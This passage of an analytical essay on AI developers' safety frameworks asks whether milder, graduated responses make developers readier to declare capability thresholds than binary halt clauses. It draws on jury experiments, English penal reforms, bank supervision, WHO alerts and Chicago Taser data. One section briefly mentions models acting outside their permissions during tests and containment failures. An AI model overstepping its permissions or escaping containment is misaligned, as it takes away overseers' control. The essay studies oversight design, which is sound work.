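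Students who could choose from all four verdicts acquitted 44% of the time, not significantly different from the 49% acquittal rate when manslaughter was the only alternative. Adding milder verdicts therefore reduced acquittals about as much as replacing the murder charge with a mild one. Likewise, a developer that added milder responses might become more willing to declare that a threshold has been crossed, even if it kept its halt clause. But students could convict the driver of manslaughter without risking a murder sentence. A developer would have a similar assurance only if the declaration did not automatically trigger a halt.

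### Where the middle option takes its choices from

In the jury and climate experiments, adding a middle option reduced both inaction, as the honest-declaration view predicts, and the severe response, as the off-ramp view predicts. In the table, "no action" means acquittal or adopting neither policy, and the severe response is a first-degree murder conviction or the carbon tax.

| Case | No action, without a middle option | No action, with one | Severe response, without a middle option | Severe response, with one |
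|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting, ambiguous evidence | 54% | 8% | 46% | 8% |
| Traffic death, strong evidence | 43% | 7% | 57% | 7% |
| Traffic death, conflicting evidence | 80% | 36% | 20% | 0% |
| Traffic death, moderate evidence | 87.5% | 47% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Traffic death, weak evidence | 100% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| Climate policy, costs of the tax described in full | 55% | At most 17.5% | 45% | 26% |

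The climate figures for inaction follow from the published results. When only the tax was available, the 55% who rejected it did nothing. When the nudge was also available, 82.5% supported it, so at most 17.5% rejected both. Adding the nudge substantially reduced both support for the tax and the share of people who did nothing.

In the traffic case, the evidence affected which verdicts the middle options replaced. With strong evidence, first-degree convictions fell by 50 percentage points and acquittals by 36, so the middle verdicts mostly replaced severe ones. With conflicting evidence, acquittals fell by 44 points and first-degree convictions by 20. With weak evidence, there were no severe verdicts to replace. These figures are rough because each percentage comes from only 15 to 22 students. Still, the pattern matches the numerical model, in which a middle option replaces halts only where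 the evidence would otherwise have led to them.

With more verdicts to choose from, students convicted more often but punished less on average, so the conviction rate alone does not show how severe they were. When they could only acquit or convict of first-degree murder, the conviction rate was 24% and the average sentence was 6 years per defendant, counting each verdict as its shortest possible sentence. With all four verdicts available, the conviction rate rose to 56%, but the average sentence fell to about 1.2 years.

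The shorter sentences were a loss only if the driver deserved a longer one. Kaplan and Simon suspected that students considered murder too serious a charge for a traffic death. If so, the middle verdicts corrected a bad set of options. Similarly, replacing a halt with a milder measure is a loss only if the halt was warranted.

### From individuals to companies

No published experiment appears to have tested how changing the available responses affects which safety measures a company or a team of executives chooses. The closest evidence comes from individual professionals. Simonson and Tversky repeated several of their problems with business executives, but these concerned consumer products. The climate researchers surveyed 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked in roles that influenced policy. Support for the carbon tax was 76% when they considered it first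 and 59% when they considered the nudge first. For an expansion of social security, the equivalent figures were 64% and 54%, a difference that was not quite significant in the whole sample. Among those with policymaking experience, the effect was significant on both subjects, so expertise did not protect them from it, though each was still answering a hypothetical question alone.

Low stakes could lead experiments to overstate or understate real effects. Wilson and Donnerstein's *Guilty or Not Guilty?* compared mock jurors who believed they were deciding a real person's fate with others who knew the case was hypothetical. In the first of three experiments, the defendant's character influenced judgements of guilt only when the case was hypothetical, but it affected the recommended punishment in both groups. Some laboratory biases may therefore disappear when a decision has real consequences.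 Kaplan and Simon, however, expected penalties to have stronger effects when the sentences were real.

Severity should also matter more in a company because an executive who orders a halt, unlike a juror, bears some of the resulting losses. Competitors, which the students did not have, could increase those losses.

Group discussion does not necessarily correct individual leanings. In research on juries, the verdict most jurors preferred in the first vote became the final verdict more than 90% of the time. A board might behave similarly, but jurors hear from two opposing sides and receive their options from a judge, while board members often depend on executives for both the evidence and the list of options.

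Mock jurors also had to decide on the evidence they were given, whereas a developer can delay the decision. The results may therefore understate how much a severe response discourages declarations.

A more useful experiment would give teams of experienced risk managers the same ambiguous test results. Some teams could only halt, others would have a full response ladder, and the rest would have a ladder whose milder steps expired after a fixed time. Half the teams would learn that a competitor was continuing. Before any discussion, each member would privately estimate the danger. The experimenters would then record the team's declaration, its response and any request for more tests. Comparing the private estimates with the declarations would measure honesty, and comparing responses across the three sets of options would show how many halts the milder measures replaced.

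## What courts, bank supervision, public health and policing show

Jurors, bank supervisors, health officials and police officers all face versions of the developer's choice. In each field, someone has changed the available responses, or tried to, and the results are on record. Their decisions had real consequences, unlike those in most choice experiments. But hardly any of them were judging their own conduct, and none stood to lose customers to a rival by acting.

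### Juries after Parliament abolished the death penalty

By the early 1800s, English law allowed the death penalty for more than 200 offences. Parliament gradually abolished it for many of them, including shoplifting in 1820, housebreaking in 1833, burglary and robbery in 1837, and rape in 1841. Most people convicted of these offences then faced transportation, or forced removal to a penal colony in Australia. *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2018) uses the different abolition dates to measure how the death penalty affected verdicts at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court.

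The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in convictions for an offence when its penalty was reformed with the change for offences whose penalty stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that affected verdicts for all offences equally. The sample covers about 105,000 cases from 1803 to 1871.

Abolition raised the chance of conviction on any charge by 7.6 percentage points, or about 11%. This result is fragile, because a stricter statistical test in Bindler and Hjalmarsson's appendix gives a p-value of 0.11. The evidence is much firmer for convictions on the original charge, which rose by about 16 points. Among convicted defendants, the share found guilty only of a lesser offence fell by 15 points.

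Before the reforms, a jury that thought death too harsh could acquit or convict on a lesser charge. Convicting on a lesser charge was easy in theft cases, because the law often graded theft by the value of the goods. Jurors could avoid a death sentence by finding that the defendant had stolen less than, say, five shillings' worth. Most violent crimes had no such alternative.

In an interview for Probable Causation's *Episode 31* (2020), Hjalmarsson said that abolition raised convictions for violent and sexual offences by 37%, but convictions for property offences by only 2%, which was not statistically significant. For property offences, the main change was a 21% rise in convictions on the original charge. Violent crimes and thefts differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the reforms themselves. Still, it suggests that the option of a lesser verdict led juries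 to convict thieves they would otherwise have acquitted, although the verdicts misstated what had been stolen.

A developer could do something similar by rating a model High when the evidence points to Critical. The developer in the numerical model could likewise avoid a binding halt clause by reporting a lower probability of danger. The honest-declaration view therefore requires evidence that developers report the right level of danger, not just that they report some danger.

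The higher conviction rate might have had another cause, such as stronger evidence. Bindler and Hjalmarsson found no jump in the number of cases after the reforms, and a search of the trial reports for words such as "witness" and "police" gave no sign that the evidence had improved. Those words are only a rough guide to the quality of evidence. Old Bailey trials in the early 1800s were also very different from modern trials and lasted about eight minutes on average.

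A second natural experiment suggests the same thing. The American Revolution stopped transportation to the colonies in 1776, and courts instead sent many convicts to prison or to prison ships on the Thames, which the researchers treat as lighter punishments. Probable Causation reports that, for crimes that did not carry the death penalty, juries had been 8% less likely to convict while transportation was available. When transportation resumed, convictions fell, as expected, but the change was not statistically significant. Nearly every non-capital offence had carried transportation, so there was no comparison group, and the war could explain some of the difference.

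Sympathy for the defendant also seems to have mattered. Abolition raised convictions for violent crime by 30 points for women and 18 for men, which suggests that juries had been especially unwilling to expose women to a death sentence. Managers are likely to have more sympathy for their own company than jurors have for a stranger.

### When Parliament added a middle penalty

The nineteenth-century reforms removed the most severe penalty, whereas an earlier law came closer to adding an intermediate one. From 1718, the Transportation Act let judges sentence many offenders directly to seven years of hard labour in the American colonies. This was much harsher than a whipping, a branding or a fine, but milder than death. *The Unintended Consequences of Penal Reform* (2012) looked for a sudden change in London sentences in 1718, using records from 1684 to 1775.

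The new penalty mostly replaced the milder ones. The share of convicts sentenced to whipping, branding or a fine fell by 56.7 percentage points, while the share sentenced to death fell by 8.5 points. The share sentenced to death fell by 13.3 points for theft but rose by 18.6 points for other crimes.

*The Unintended Consequences of Penal Reform* offers a possible explanation for the rise. Before 1718, if a judge sentenced someone to death, a royal pardon could free the convict with little or no punishment. Afterwards, a pardoned convict would probably be transported, so judges may have become more willing to pass death sentences. By this reasoning, a dependable middle response can make people more willing to start with the severe one, because they know what will happen if they have to back down.

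The authorities also executed a larger proportion of those sentenced to death in London, up from 20.0% in 1717 to 54.5% in 1719. Judges may already have diverted the more forgivable offenders to transportation, leaving fewer good candidates for mercy. Frequent wars affected crime and sentencing throughout the period, so the exact size of these changes is uncertain.

This is evidence against a general claim that middle options displace severe responses. But according to the Act's preface, existing punishments had failed to deter thieves, and its text was aimed largely at offenders who would otherwise have been whipped or branded. Many judges probably wanted something stronger than a whipping. A developer is more likely to want something less costly than a halt, in which case a new middle option would replace halts rather than weaker responses.

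### Automatic steps for failing banks

US bank supervisors in the 1980s had a range of penalties and wide discretion over which to use. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed how they had used that discretion. Its 1991 report *Bank Supervision* concluded that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of 72 cases. Banks with capital problems were more likely to improve when regulators used the strongest measures available, and those that received milder measures did not improve.

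Bank supervision provides the clearest evidence of the four fields for the off-ramp view. Regulators with several possible responses chose weak ones about half the time, even though the burden of stronger ones would not have fallen directly on them. The comparison of outcomes is less certain because regulators may have saved their strongest measures for banks that were easier to rescue.

Congress responded in 1991 with Prompt Corrective Action, a ladder of mandatory steps. It depends on a bank's capital, the cushion of owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund have to pay. The law sorts banks into five categories:

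- Well capitalised and adequately capitalised banks operate without mandatory corrective steps, though some limits apply.
- An undercapitalised bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and its growth is restricted.
- A significantly undercapitalised bank faces further measures, which can include replacing its managers or selling shares.
- For a critically undercapitalised bank, whose tangible equity is 2% of its assets or less, regulators must normally appoint a receiver or conservator within 90 days.

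The last step resembles a halt clause with a deadline, except that an outside agency enforces it. Regulators can grant extensions but must justify them under the law, and the bank cannot decide for itself that its temporary measures are good enough.

The financial crisis severely tested the system. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted more than 300 failures of insured institutions since 2007, at an estimated cost of almost $60 billion to the deposit insurance fund. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (2011) found that regulators had implemented the steps appropriately, but that the steps' reliance on capital and the suddenness of the downturn had limited their effect.

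Capital is a late sign of trouble, because a bank that makes reckless loans during a boom can report good profits and ample capital until its borrowers stop paying. American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels* summarised GAO's conclusion that capital lags other indicators, and that relying on it had done little to save troubled banks or limit the government's costs. In a separate review of credit unions, measures of loan quality and liquidity showed promise as earlier warnings.

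The law therefore reduced regulators' freedom to delay once capital had fallen, but it did not make them act before then. GAO had foreseen part of the problem in 1991, when it recommended tying forceful action to specific unsafe banking practices. According to GAO's *Deposit Insurance*, Congress tied the mandatory escalating actions to capital and put other safety standards in a separate section. The reviews cannot show how many more banks would have failed under the old discretionary system, or how much more those failures would have cost.

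One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement has a similar weakness, because it is met only after months of greatly accelerated research. Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met by progress that is expected but has not yet happened, which allows earlier action but depends more on judgement.

Developers could add triggers based on earlier signs of trouble, such as the number of times models act outside their permissions during tests. OpenAI's containment failures in July and September 2026 would have added to that count even where no capability threshold applied. Developers would then have an incentive to keep the count down by classifying incidents leniently, much as a bank can delay recognising bad loans. Bank examiners can inspect the loan files, but outside evaluators have only recently gained comparable access to some developers' systems and cannot impose the next step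 in a graduated response.

### The World Health Organization's emergency declaration

Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides, with advice from a committee of experts, whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". For years this was a yes-or-no choice, with no lower formal alert. A declaration may lead other countries to restrict travel and trade, so the country with the outbreak has a reason to resist one.

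WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa in August 2014, more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak. The following year, a review panel suggested that WHO consider adding an intermediate level of alert so that it could warn the world sooner. In January 2020, WHO's emergency committee could not agree on whether the new coronavirus was an emergency. It described the choice between declaring an emergency and not declaring one as too restrictive, and asked WHO to consider an intermediate alert. The Director-General declared the emergency on 30 January, a week after the committee first failed to agree.

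An intermediate alert might have saved some of that week, but the longer delay came afterwards. Scoop's *The Amended International Health Regulations And INB* reports an independent panel's finding that many countries essentially did not act on the declaration. In many cases they acted only after WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, 41 days after the declaration. The panel also concluded that the regulations served "to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action".

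Governments debated intermediate alerts while negotiating changes to the regulations, but the amendments that the World Health Assembly adopted on 1 June 2024 instead added a new top level, the "pandemic emergency". According to the text published by the Council of the EU, this is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. It must also require a rapid, coordinated international response. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) described the new level as "a higher level of alarm" in *World Health Assembly agreement reached on wide-ranging, decisive package of amendments* (2024).

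The old declaration is now the lower of two emergency levels. Officials may use it sooner because it is no longer the most drastic choice, as the compromise effect in consumer experiments would suggest. But governments may take it less seriously and wait for the higher level, as many waited for the word "pandemic" in 2020. The amendments took effect only in September 2025, so there is little evidence yet of either effect.

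They also do little to make governments respond. Health Policy Watch's *The World Has Won* quotes Nina Schwalbe, an independent observer of the negotiations, who expressed "deep disappointment" that the text contained no compliance mechanism.

This case only weakly supports the claim that an all-or-nothing choice delays declarations, because nobody has measured how much sooner WHO would have acted with an intermediate level. It is better evidence that an early declaration can achieve little. A developer's announcement that a model has reached a threshold may likewise prompt no action from governments or competitors. If so, honest declarations would reduce risk mainly through the safeguards the developer itself adds.

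### Tasers in Chicago

A Taser fires two wired barbs that deliver an electric shock and briefly disable the person they hit. Police departments have bought Tasers partly in the hope that officers will use them instead of guns. Critics worry that officers will use them when talking to the person or holding them would have been enough.

*The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) tested both possibilities in Chicago. Until March 2010, the city's police department issued Tasers only to sergeants and field training officers. It then gave patrol officers about 400, aiming to have one in every car. Ba and Grogger compared the change in patrol officers' use of force with that among sergeants and training officers, who had Tasers throughout. Their data cover 36,112 reported incidents from 2005 to 2015, including 733 in which police used firearms.

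In the first two and a half years, the policy added about 0.52 Taser incidents a month for every 100 patrol officers. Milder force, such as holds and pepper spray, fell by about 0.23 incidents, while more severe force, including punches, batons and guns, hardly changed overall. The remaining 0.28 or so Taser incidents did not replace other force, so total use of force rose by just over 10%. The estimates for milder force and for the total were only marginally significant.

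Some of those additional incidents may have replaced mild force that went unrecorded, because officers always had to report using a Taser but generally did not have to report a hold if nobody was hurt. The public record of AI developers' precautions has a similar gap.

The pattern changed after late 2012, when the department bought a new model of Taser and retrained its officers. The new training materials covered medical risks and officers' legal liability in more detail. Compared with sergeants, patrol officers used less force of nearly every other kind, including major force such as kicks and baton blows. Ba and Grogger estimate that Tasers reduced total use of force by about 14% in this period.

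That reduction depends heavily on the comparison group, sergeants. Patrol officers' reported incidents barely changed, from 2.59 a month per 100 officers before they had Tasers to 2.63 after the retraining. The estimated fall comes from a rise among sergeants, from 1.62 to 2.03. If patrol officers would otherwise have followed the same trend, Tasers prevented an increase. But the estimate is too favourable if sergeants used more force for reasons that did not apply to patrol officers. The retraining covered both groups, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

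Gun use did not fall significantly in either period, but shootings are rare, so the estimate for the later period is too imprecise to rule out a substantial reduction. A follow-up, *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (Ba and Grogger, 2019), again found a large rise in Taser use without a decrease in gun use.

An earlier training exercise had suggested otherwise. In a simulated encounter with a potentially lethal suspect, 17 of 32 officers without Tasers used their guns, compared with 7 of 32 officers with Tasers. Ba and Grogger question whether such a small exercise applies to real policing. The conflicting results are also a reason for caution about choice experiments in which a middle option draws people away from a severe one, since people may choose differently in real situations.

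The first Chicago result is only partly reassuring about giving developers intermediate responses. Officers used Tasers in more situations and kept using guns. But an officer who draws a gun often fears for someone's life in the next few seconds, and a Taser may not stop the attack. An executive considering a halt has days or weeks to find a cheaper alternative, and the benefits of halting go largely to other people.

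### Who decides, what follows and who can check

The four fields differ most from frontier AI in who chooses the response and how much an outsider can verify.

| Case | Who decides | Is the next step automatic? | Can an outsider see the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Bailey, 1803 to 1871 | A jury gives the verdict and a judge the sentence | Partly, because the verdict limits the possible sentences | Yes, in public trials with published reports |
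| Transportation Act, 1718 | A judge, with pardons from the king | No | Mostly, though less so for pardons |
| Prompt Corrective Action, since 1991 | A federal regulator | Largely, as capital falls | Regulators can inspect the bank's records |
| WHO emergency declarations | The Director-General, with expert advice | No, and governments choose their own response | Partly, because WHO relies heavily on governments for information |
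| Chicago Tasers, from 2010 | The officer at the scene | No | Partly, through reports, supervisors and some investigations |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Usually the developer | Rarely | Only in part, and often on the developer's terms |

The jury results apply best to a developer that judges its own case. They concern a very general reluctance to reach a finding that leads to a harsh result, which jurors showed even with no money at stake. Holding trials in public did not prevent the distortion. Anyone who followed a case could see when a jury undervalued stolen goods, but nobody overruled the verdict for that reason. Giving outside evaluators access to test results may therefore achieve little if they can only describe a developer's error and cannot correct it.

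The results for banks support automatic steps only where regulators have legal authority over the bank, can inspect its accounts, and do not lose their own jobs or savings when it closes. A developer that writes the same steps into its own framework enforces them on itself and, like the bank, reports the numbers and benefits from delay. The finding about late indicators also applies to developers, because a trigger tied to the wrong measure will come too late whoever enforces it.

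Tasers and penal transportation are poor guides to whether intermediate responses make halts rarer. Police officers and eighteenth-century judges often had their own reasons to use the severe response, and adding a milder one did not remove them. A developer under commercial pressure, by contrast, usually has a reason to avoid halting. Both cases do show that a middle option can replace weaker measures, which matters for any company that would otherwise have continued unchanged.

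The largest gap in this evidence is competition. Jurors who convicted and Chicago patrol officers who showed restraint had no competitors who could gain from it. The nearest case in public health is a government that reports an outbreak and loses trade or tourists to its neighbours, but research on WHO's declarations does not measure how that loss changes when a milder alert is available. Banks do compete, but the 1991 law applies the same capital rules to all insured banks. A bank therefore cannot gain an advantage by choosing a weaker closure rule, whereas frontier developers still write their own halt clauses.
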